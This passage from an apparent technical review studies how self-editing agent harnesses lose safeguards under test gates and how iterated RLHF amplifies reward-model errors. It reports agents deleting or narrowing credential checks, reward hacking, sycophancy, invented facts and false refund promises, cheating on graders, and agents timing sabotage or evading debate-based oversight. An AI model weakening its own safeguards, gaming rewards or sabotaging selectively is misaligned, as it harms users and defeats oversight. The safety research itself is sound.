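The audit veto kept every harness within the limit, but five of its six harnesses ended with a margin of only 1. That small margin matters if an operator later reuses the harness with another model. In one loop, the veto allowed three deletions in a row, leaving only the rule that a credential must match the requester's own. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5 percent of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5 percent with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The original harness had no misuse with either model.

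The deleted safeguards were interchangeable for DeepSeek but not for Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on the owner label. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs when it kept only the label, and in 89 of 200 runs without the label.

Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 percent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would have little reason to choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the differences were small. Among harnesses still protected under DeepSeek, those from gates without a significance test had only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the paired gate. The experiment therefore shows that lost margin can lead to harm, but not that it usually will. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that the best harness for one model often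 lowers another's performance on the same benchmark, which is a separate reason to retest after changing models.

Examining current behaviour more closely addresses a different problem, updates that score equally well but act less safely. In one environment in *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), two updates lead the agent to a destination with the same score and number of steps, but one makes it knock sushi off a conveyor belt. The method finds an alternative update that scores the same as the proposed one, runs both, and asks a model whether the proposed one is less safe. Over ten rounds, this reduced the share of runs with any safety degradation from 30.39 to 0.43 percent. The comparison would probably miss a masked deletion, because the agent behaves almost identically with and without the deleted rule.

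### Keeping the margin

The margin-aware gate's guarantee can carry over from one round to the next. If the current harness has a margin of at least 2, it stays protected after any one deletion. If the gate also confirms that the new harness would stay protected after any one further deletion, the new harness has a margin of at least 2 as well, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. This requires exact measurements and edits that only delete whole safeguards. Each check by So and colleagues used 30 runs and would pass a harness with a true harm rate of 10 percent about 18 percent of the time. Four of the six final harnesses had a margin of 1. In three loops that allowed free rewriting, the gate also let the matching rule become weaker, because the gate tests whether safeguards are redundant, not how they are worded.

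Another remedy is to stop the agent from editing safety text. In four loops with free rewriting, the researchers restored that text before each test. The final harnesses solved 72.5 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 40 percent for the original, and misused credentials in 1.9 percent of runs with Qwen3-30B. This remedy requires someone to decide what counts as safety text. One agent added a tip outside the frozen section that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

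The remedies reduce task success more when safeguards slow the agent down. In a version of OpsSim that allowed only three steps per task, the greedy gate's final harnesses solved every ordinary task, but most were unprotected. Freezing the rule about asking the owner and using the margin-aware gate each kept all six loops protected, but success fell to 95 percent with the frozen rule and 65 percent with the margin-aware gate. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards in software that the agent can't modify, which avoids relying on the gate to preserve them.

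So and colleagues recorded their predictions before each round of experiments. Of the 177 predictions, 113 were right, 49 were wrong, 9 were partly right, and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, 7 held. Most of the other seven had results in the expected direction but weaker or stronger than predicted. One failed prediction limits what masking can explain. The researchers expected the veto gate to protect harnesses with exactly one safeguard per trap, where no deletion could be masked, but five of six loops became unprotected. Each deletion exposed only one of four kinds of trap, and a batch with about four traps often contained none of that kind. An audit with 120 runs caught every such deletion. The researchers developed their account of chance acceptance only after their prediction that deletions in AppWorld would bring real gains had failed.

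### Recovering from the initial version

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is better to repair an unsafe agent from its failed version or from the original. They took 42 permission-checking programs that had become unsafe through repeated editing, then gave the same editing models the same test failures and either the failed program or the original correct one to revise. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editor worked from the failed version, compared with one when it worked from the original. A likely reason is that the original already contains the necessary permission check, whereas an editor working from the failed version has to work out what is missing.

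The advantage of starting from the original program came mostly from one editor, Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe when working from the failed version and none when working from the original. Returning to the original didn't prevent new failures. In a separate experiment on tasks that require a user's consent, 72 correct programs went through 12 rounds of editing. When each edit built on the previous version, 61 programs became unsafe at some point and 48 were unsafe at the end. When every edit started from the original, 63 became unsafe at some point, but only 7 were unsafe at the end.

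A gate can also detect a failure without ending it. If the current program and all proposed replacements fail the tests, many loops keep running the current program. Zhang and colleagues counted 346 rounds in which this left an unsafe program in use. Outdated scores had the same effect. After a change in the permission rules, 22 of 48 archives kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, even though each also contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs fixed this on the original tests, but three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events. The safest policy was to return to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or to pause if none does. Under this policy, all 288 programs in the main experiment ended fully correct and cost 43.5 percent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

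If the agent always edited the original harness, deletions of redundant safeguards would not accumulate. If each proposal could delete only one safeguard, a harness that started with a margin of 2 would never have its margin fall below 1. But the agent could not build on earlier improvements, and So and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Constructed deletions and natural edits

The stress loops propose removing a whole safeguard in every round, which puts far more pressure on safety rules than ordinary editing does. So and colleagues designed them to study how gates respond, not to estimate how often real agents lose safeguards. When they asked DeepSeek to make the harness cheaper in its own way, a model acting as judge flagged 12 of 50 proposals as weakening a safeguard. When they asked DeepSeek only to add tips, the judge flagged none of 40 proposals.

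DeepSeek rarely deleted a rule and more often narrowed it. One rewrite required the agent to check the account after login only when it was unsure who owned the credential. When this version was the only safeguard, it allowed misuse in 63 percent of trap runs, compared with 38 percent for the original rule. In the loops with free rewriting, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points, so these safety losses resemble the deletions that bring real gains more than those that pass the gates by chance.

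The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times without asking it to cut costs. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two also turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. This caused no harm with DeepSeek. Qwen3-30B, however, misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. With so few runs this is only a case study, and it involves an added instruction rather than a deleted one, whose effect the remaining rules masked.

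Repeated code editing provides closer evidence of unplanned deletions. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a much older model, revise programs for ten rounds. In 43.7 percent of 96 runs, the final program had more vulnerabilities than the first. When the researchers added a gate that scanned each version for known flaws, the share of runs with hidden losses, such as deleted input checks, rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. This happened because removing a check does not always create a pattern that the scanner recognises. Some harness optimisers also delete code that never runs during testing. Shah and Kathrotia warn that this can remove defences against rare faults, and they recommend deliberately triggering such faults in tests.

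Sometimes a safety rule is redundant because the model already does what it requires. In a simulated customer-service task, So and colleagues removed the rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes, so tests with that model would have provided no evidence to a gate that the rule was needed.

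## Human-feedback training with a reward model retrained each round

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the evaluator stays the same from round to round. But when developers train a language model on human preferences, they learn the evaluator, a reward model, from data and often retrain it each round.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that people need a lot of time to write such answers. Developers therefore next give people an easier task, picking the better of two replies the model has written to the same message.

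A reward model then learns to predict these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only differences matter. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores of two separately trained reward models have no common zero.

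In the third step, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value of

(average score) − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is usually the model as it was before this step, and β is the number of points subtracted from the reward for each unit of KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these steps and adds that production systems usually go through them more than once. Developers keep revising the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward model.

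### What the penalty promises in one round

For any message, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability of a reply = (reference probability) × exp(score/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one reply scores β more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If all scores lie within a range R, no reply becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The average score also rises by at least β times the KL divergence, since otherwise keeping the reference policy would have been better.

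Suppose that in 1 percent of its replies to a certain complaint, the retailer's assistant says a refund is on its way when it has not issued one. The people who compare replies can't see the refund records and like the reassuring answer, so the reward model scores it β higher than an honest one. One round raises the share of these false promises to 2.7 percent. If the reward model overrated them by 10β, one round would raise the share to 99.6 percent. The penalty limits the effect of an error of known size, but the developers don't know the size. Its two guarantees cover the learned score and the distance from the reference policy, not true quality.

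### Why low error on the training data is not enough

A reward model that rarely errs on its training data may seem safe to optimise. But the exact solution shows how little this can mean. To make up half of all replies after one round, a reply with reference probability p has to outscore the others by

β × log((1 − p)/p)

The overrating needed to make a reply common is 4.6β if the reply has a probability of 1 percent and 13.8β if it has a probability of one in a million. If the reply is no better than the others, and the reward model rates the others correctly, the model's average error over the reference policy's replies is 0.046β in the first case and 0.000014β in the second. As a reply becomes rarer, its contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion, while the overrating needed to make it common grows only logarithmically.

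Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this. They call training data *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on those data leads to an acceptable policy. To judge a policy, they measure how far it falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. Data that include every possible reply are safe if ε is small enough, but their condition puts ε below about

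0.7 × (allowed shortfall) × (probability of the rarest reply in the data)

If the allowed shortfall is 10 percent and the reply has a one-in-a-million probability, ε must be below 0.00000007. This condition cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

For any fixed ε, data are unsafe if some bad policy uses only replies that make up less than ε of the data. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that could answer a dangerous question in many languages, or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one such style will be nearly absent from the data, and a reward model can score it far too highly without much effect on its average error. If there are more than 100 non-overlapping styles and ε is 1 percent, no choice of data is safe, because the styles can't each make up at least 1 percent of the data. The same failure can occur with a penalty for leaving the reference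 policy, but the bad replies have to be even rarer.

These are worst-case results. They establish that a harmful reward model could fit the data, and leave open how often training would produce one.

Recent experiments show that optimising against an ordinary judge can make a model repeat users' mistakes more often, even with a KL penalty. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and it agreed with the user only 3.1 percent of the time. The researchers then used a judge that favoured agreement as the reward and calculated the exact optimum with a KL penalty. That policy gave the wrong answer 37.7 percent of the time.

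Correcting the judge with 256 true labels barely helped when the labelled answers came from the original model, and the error stayed above 33 percent. About 97 percent of those answers were right. When the researchers gave more weight to answers that could become likely after optimisation against this judge or one close to it, half of the labelled answers were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1 percent.

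They also trained a four-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded complete records of vital signs. After they revised the judge using eight typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When they chose the eight notes by the new method, the share fell to 1.0 percent. Another language model checked the notes in place of the physicians who would normally do so.

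*Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured it within a single round in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and used two larger reward models to measure true quality. After 600 training steps, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in learned score was not matched by a gain in true quality. Under the usual KL penalty, true quality levelled off but did not collapse.

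The policies' behaviour changed greatly even though the average stayed stable. After training with one reward model, they invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 and 95 percent. After training with the other, they left 67 and 98 percent of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent.

### Moving the reference policy

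Developers who repeat the cycle have to decide which policy the penalty refers to. If it is always the last round's policy, the exact solution applies again to its own output. With a fixed score r, and with ∝ meaning "proportional to",

π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ × exp(2r/β)

and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ × exp(kr/β)

One round of training from the original policy with a penalty of β/k would produce the same policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same result for diffusion models and says it can lead the model to exploit the reward.

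In the refund example, each round multiplies the odds of a false promise by e. The table compares this with the results for a fixed reference policy and for one that moves only halfway.

| Rounds | Original policy as reference | Halfway reference | Last policy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 6.6% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

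Every round satisfies its own guarantee. No policy has a KL divergence above 0.13 from the one before it, and the ten divergences add up to 0.49, but the tenth policy's divergence from the original is 4.56.

The halfway reference comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, who analyse references proportional to

(last policy)^α × (original policy)^(1 − α)

With fixed scores, the update is a contraction with c = α, so the drift is at most 1/(1 − α) times the change from one round. This limit is twice the one-round change at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9 it is ten times that change, and a drift that large again makes false promises almost certain.

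Chen and colleagues also let the policy generate the replies that people compare. If people rank the replies consistently, and prefer a reply more strongly the further it ranks above the other, training with a fully moving reference eventually puts all the probability on the top reply. The assistant then loses variety even if the ranking is right, and if the ranking is wrong, it gives the same bad answer every time. The researchers simulated the process on 4,924 sets of four replies, using preferences derived from human ratings. Variety fell sharply towards zero as they increased α.

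If the developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the scores add up instead:

π_k ∝ π₀ × exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β)

An error's effect keeps growing if all the reward models share it, but is limited if only one makes it. The sum also determines how much a correction helps. Suppose false promises have reached a 60 percent share after five rounds. If the next reward model scores them the same as honest replies, the share stays at 60 percent. If it scores them β lower than honest replies, it takes five more rounds at that difference to get back to 1 percent. If the reference were the original policy, one round with this corrected model would bring the share down to 0.4 percent.

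A retrained reward model can rank responses correctly but double every difference between their scores, which has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty. Developers who keep β fixed may therefore loosen the penalty without noticing.

There are still practical reasons to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs for reasoning, the penalty can dominate the objective until the policy hardly changes. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that learning could continue. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with keeping the reference fixed and reducing the penalty weight to β/i in round i. In theory, the two methods have the same optimum in every round, but the resets gave better results, probably because real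 training stops short of the optimum and a recent reference keeps the policy near replies that have already turned out well. The calculation therefore describes where repeated rounds lead if each one runs to completion, and a short round may move the policy only part of the way.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Retraining the reward model addresses a separate problem, which is that the replies it has to score become less like the ones it learned from. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring replies, where they had little data. They responded by repeating the whole cycle. They collected comparisons of the latest policy's replies, trained a new reward model, and then trained a new policy, starting again from the model before reinforcement learning.

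The following year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward deteriorates as optimisation increases. They used a large reward model in place of people, which let them calculate the "true" score of any reply. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced overoptimisation, while the size of the policy did not change the shape of the true-reward curve.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended this kind of experiment to four rounds. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a reward model with seven billion stood in for the human judge. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and the judge chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting point and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps.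 They tested the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated nearly every design with eight random seeds.

The KL penalty was very weak. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 adds a penalty of only 0.02 points, so the experiment mostly tests what retraining the reward model can do with little help from the KL penalty.

Retraining the reward model greatly reduced overoptimisation, but some remained in every design. In the first round, the judge's score collapsed once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still scored above zero at that divergence. The gap between the learned score and the judge's score narrowed with each round, but only slightly after about the third. Part of the problem was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution,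 the reward model's scores and the judge's still moved apart at high divergence in all four rounds.

Training the reward model on comparisons pooled from all rounds worked best. Training only on the latest round's comparisons did worst, and training on a sample of the same size drawn from every round did only slightly better. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the other two, so its advantage probably comes more from the amount of data than from the mixture of rounds. Pooling also makes the reward model take more compute to train with every round.

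Combining the reward models was less effective. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters gave no clear improvement over using only the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling.

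The same simulated judge, with the same parameters, chose between the replies in every round and measured the final quality. This made the four rounds comparable and gave the reward models a fixed target. Human judges disagree with each other, tire and are replaced, and their preferences can change as they use the system. The simulated judge's own mistakes would also go undetected. If the seven-billion-parameter model preferred replies with false promises, a reward model that learned the same preference would count as more accurate. The results therefore show that retraining can bring a reward model closer to a stable judge, but not whether it brings the policy closer to what people want.

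### Restarting or continuing

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round's policy. The first design restarted from the original model each round, as Bai and colleagues had done. The second continued from the last round's policy. The third started from a weighted average of the parameters of the last round's starting point and its resulting policy, and measured the KL penalty from that average. The second design is the limiting case of the third in which the last round's policy gets all the weight.

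Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the first and second rounds, and their average score from the judge did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A design that used the same sampled comparisons but restarted each time improved in every round, so the damage came from the starting point rather than the data. Prolonged optimisation had also left the continued policies with little variety in their outputs, so a better reward model had few alternatives to reinforce.

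Starting partway did better, improving steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. It worked better with the larger reward models. Wolf and colleagues think that with more rounds it might match restarting.

Restarting has drawbacks too. It discards whatever the last policy learned, except what the new reward model can teach again, and it limits each policy to the changes that one round of training can make. That limit helps the safety argument. A restart removes faults that a policy acquired in earlier rounds, and if the penalty also refers to the original policy, the same bound of exp(R/β) applies in round fifty as in round one, provided the developers keep the range of scores from growing.

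### When fresh data reinforce an error

More comparisons from the latest policy do not always improve the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a loop in which the policy's replies determine what the reward model learns next. A reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly must misjudge some replies, and its training data influence which ones. If the policy moves towards replies that the model overrates, those replies fill the next training set, and retraining on them can reinforce the error.

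Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this influence because it treats the reward model as fixed during each update. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term. For a simple reward model trained on known true values, an approximate version is

−(learned score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to the model's parameters)²

The term lowers the reward for an overrated reply whose score would change a lot with retraining. Since the true value is unknown in practice, a proposed estimate uses the last two versions of the reward model. If a reply's score has just fallen, the earlier version probably overrated it, and the policy should rely less on the current score.

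The first test of the idea was a simulation with a known best answer. The standard method approached that answer and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it and stayed. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values. The simulation kept only the 50 most recent examples for retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results with pooled data.

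With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 rounds, the version that used true preferences won 440 comparisons against the standard method and lost 256, with 121 ties. The version that used the practical estimate had a much smaller advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that the standard method got worse over the 500 rounds.

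### Recalibration in larger systems

The policies in these multi-round experiments are tiny by 2026 standards. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger policy, with 27 billion parameters, to propose changes to how other language models learn. Testing every proposal would have taken more than a million hours of processor time, so another model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted the results from a list of past experiments. These predictions served as the reward.

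The run had 96 training steps. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers carried out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the list. They compared this with a version whose list never changed, and continued both to step 128 with one further recalibration. The unchanged predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent at the end, which is worse than guessing. The recalibrated predictor was still right 61 percent of the time.

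The original predictor forecast a gain from one change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model, but the change made the model worse. Without recalibration, the change's share of the policy's NanoChat proposals rose from 30 to 79 percent by step 64. After the first recalibration, which included the change's real result, its share fell to 8 percent.

The choice of proposals to test mattered as much as the number. With 200 real experiments in total, testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 on the researchers' scale, compared with 10.8 for testing randomly chosen proposals from the current policy and 14.8 for adding 100 random experiments at the start. Dandapanthula and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice matters, since a label is most useful on a reply that optimisation is about to make common.

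Unlike the continued policies of Wolf and colleagues, this one recovered without a restart. Timing may explain the difference, because the unchanged predictor's overestimates rose sharply only after step 64, by which time the other version had already been corrected twice. Errors in this task were also easier to correct than errors in human feedback, because an experiment's measurable result does not depend on who is judging, whereas a customer may prefer a false promise every time.

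Other developers check for exploitation throughout training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large run on agent tasks in which a grader gave zero reward to confirmed cases of cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts for both models in the run. This figure excludes cheating that the grader missed, and this kind of training pushes the policy toward such cases.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) changes the reward during training. A language model searches the policy's recent replies for new ways of exploiting the reward model and writes a description of each. A judge penalises later replies that match a description. For the retailer, this could add a penalty for false promises within days of the first one, provided the language model can detect that no refund was issued.

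## Convergence and regret proofs for online preference learning

Wolf and colleagues followed retrained reward models for four rounds, but proofs can cover any number. Several proofs now exist for online preference learning, in which people compare replies from the current policy and the next update uses their choices.

Fresh comparisons help because a reward model is most reliable on replies like those it learned from. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that its error in rating a whole policy is at most

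(typical error on the training data) × √(average squared probability ratio)

The ratio divides a reply's probability under the policy by its probability in the training data. Suppose the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and false promises about refunds make up 1 percent of the training replies. If the policy makes such promises in 2.7 percent of its replies, the bound is still 0.05, but if it makes them in 60 percent, the bound rises to 0.30. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy brings the ratio back to 1.

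### Regret and its known rates

*Regret* is the total shortfall, over all rounds, against the best fixed policy. In preference learning, researchers usually keep RLHF's penalised score, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, but use the true reward instead of a learned one. With J for this score, the regret after T rounds is

Σ [J(best policy) − J(policy in round t)]

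A round in these proofs is usually a single comparison, so the retailer might go through a thousand rounds in a week. If regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

Earlier proofs gave regret of order √T, according to *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025). *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to order log T for the penalised score J. Its algorithm is *optimistic*, meaning that it overrates replies on which it has little data so that the policy tries them.

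Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that optimism is unnecessary. In each round of their method, the current policy writes one reply, the original policy writes another, and a person picks the better one. The algorithm refits its estimate to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were correct.

This works because the KL penalty keeps every reply's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its original value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, the same factor multiplies the regret bound, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Ignoring the other constants, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 1, the full range of rewards, only after about 276,000 comparisons. The corresponding factor in Zhao and colleagues' bound is only 1/β, or 10, but their algorithm observes rewards directly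 instead of comparisons.

The log T proofs for preference learning assume that people's choices follow one fixed rule and that the algorithm's candidate rules include it. That rule is often the Bradley–Terry model, although Wu, Yang and colleagues also allow preferences that no reward function can represent. The messages must come from one unchanging distribution, and the penalty must always be measured against the original policy. That policy has to cover the good replies, because a penalised policy can never give a reply that the original policy never gives. The *eluder dimension*, which measures how much new comparisons can still differ from the algorithm's predictions after many earlier ones, must also be small. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that regret grows similarly slowly for penalties other than KL, if the data are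 varied enough.

Such proofs can still hold when judges make random mistakes. To protect judges' privacy, Wu, Thareja and colleagues use a program that flips some of the judges' choices at random. Flipping 27 percent of a fixed set of comparisons makes the data about a fifth as useful, but the algorithm knows the rate and can correct for it. It can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, so it learns that mistake as part of their preference.

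Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that regret can stay below a fixed number if it counts only the reply that the learned reward ranks first. The proof requires the best reply to every message to beat all the others by some minimum margin, under every reward function the algorithm considers. The chance of ranking the wrong reply first then falls exponentially. For example, if that chance were 0.99ᵗ after t comparisons, the expected number of rounds with a wrong top reply would never exceed 100. But this measure leaves out the randomly drawn replies that customers receive while the system is learning. The margin assumption is also hard to defend for free text, where two wordings of the same answer can be almost equally good.

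### What a small average permits

A regret bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Over T = 10,000 rounds, a bound of √T would allow a policy to fail completely 100 times in a row if it were perfect in the other 9,900 rounds. A bound of log T would still allow nine complete failures. If the worst reply can do 500 times as much damage as an ordinary bad one, the reward scale has to be 500 times as wide, and the bound rises by the same factor.

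A policy with zero regret can still cause harm, because regret is measured against the policy that is best by the judges' preferences. In the earlier refund example, judges rate false promises β higher than honest replies, so the best policy raises the share of false promises from 1 to 2.7 percent, and training reduces regret by making them more common. Even if judges rated them β lower, the best policy would still make false promises 0.37 percent of the time.

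The best policy may also change, for instance when the retailer rewrites its refund rules. The bound then needs an extra term for how far the target moves. A standard analysis of gradient descent, which goes back to Martin Zinkevich in 2003, shows this for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Scale distances so that the set of allowed policies is 1 across and the loss changes by at most 1 over that distance. With a well-chosen step size, regret is at most

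√(T × (1 + 2P))

where P is the total distance the target moves. The table shows the average regret per round that each bound allows, with other constants set to 1.

| Rounds | √T, fixed target | log T, fixed target | √T, target moving 0.001 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.045 |

With a steadily moving target, the average levels off instead of falling to zero.

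The preference-learning algorithms above also give old and new comparisons equal weight, which is a problem when judges' preferences change. Suppose judges prefer false promises 80 percent of the time for fifty weeks, then gain access to the refund records and prefer false promises only 20 percent of the time. The pooled data would still favour false promises for another fifty weeks. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but their simulated judge never changed.

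### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a safety argument on regret bounds in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions that pass before a policy trained on the latest data is in use. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

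ρk√T

In this argument, a decision's score is the expected outcome if the system makes that decision and acts as intended from then on. The total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, much as in the performance difference lemma. If developers could train on this score, ordinary training would directly reduce the total loss. The system would make mistakes on new kinds of input at first, but it would train on those inputs as they arrived, and under the low-stakes assumption these early mistakes are acceptable.

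The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on k. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles k = 1,000 conversations between weekly updates, and the worst it can do in each is pay one improper refund. After a year, T is 52,000 and k√T is about 228,000, which is more than the number of conversations. The bound becomes informative only after k² conversations, or a thousand weeks. For convex problems, a sharper analysis of delayed feedback replaces k√T with √(kT), which allows about 7,200 improper refunds in the first year. Updating more often would tighten both bounds.

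Neural networks are not convex, so neither bound strictly applies to them. Christiano replies that poor optimisation would hold back an aligned system as much as a misaligned one, and that the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. A retailer might care more about how the assistant compares with the staff it replaced. The aligned system used for comparison also changes as the policy becomes more capable. Christiano expects similar bounds to hold then, and would accept a comparison with a single aligned system from the end of training. No one can calculate the ideal score, because some consequences take years to appear. He therefore aims only to match the aligned system in expectation, given what is known at the time.

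The low-stakes assumption fails if a system can corrupt its own training or seize control before the next update. Slow harm is possible even when the assumption holds. Christiano warns that a situation "can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. More training would not help, because the evaluator would score each piece as acceptable. He chose the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes, and he doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

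### Online training in the debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and returns a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

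Developers train the agent through *debate*. One copy of the model argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a simulation of human judgement decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
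4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

For the third claim, every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never falls below ρε′. If ε′ is 1 percent, about 100 of every 10,000 actions can be errors that training will not remove.

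The fourth claim therefore depends on how many bad actions serious harm would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 percent of them bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 25 bad actions. If bad actions occurred independently, fewer than one run in 20,000 would contain 25 or more. But an agent that chose when to act badly could keep the same average over 100 runs by taking no bad actions in 60 of them and 25 in each of the other 40.

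To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues rely on online training within each run, and on the resets to stop runs from coordinating. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or coordinate across runs without communicating, because every run uses the same model. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to commit sabotage. And training can't reinforce a strategy that a debater deliberately avoids trying, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out such avoidance.

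*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system when it is deployed instead of managing its hazards throughout its life. The debate sketch partly avoids this by including training during use. But each update changes the agent, so developers would have to keep renewing the evidence for the first two claims. In high-stakes settings the third and fourth claims fail, because a single error could be catastrophic before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

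### When the reward depends on the policy

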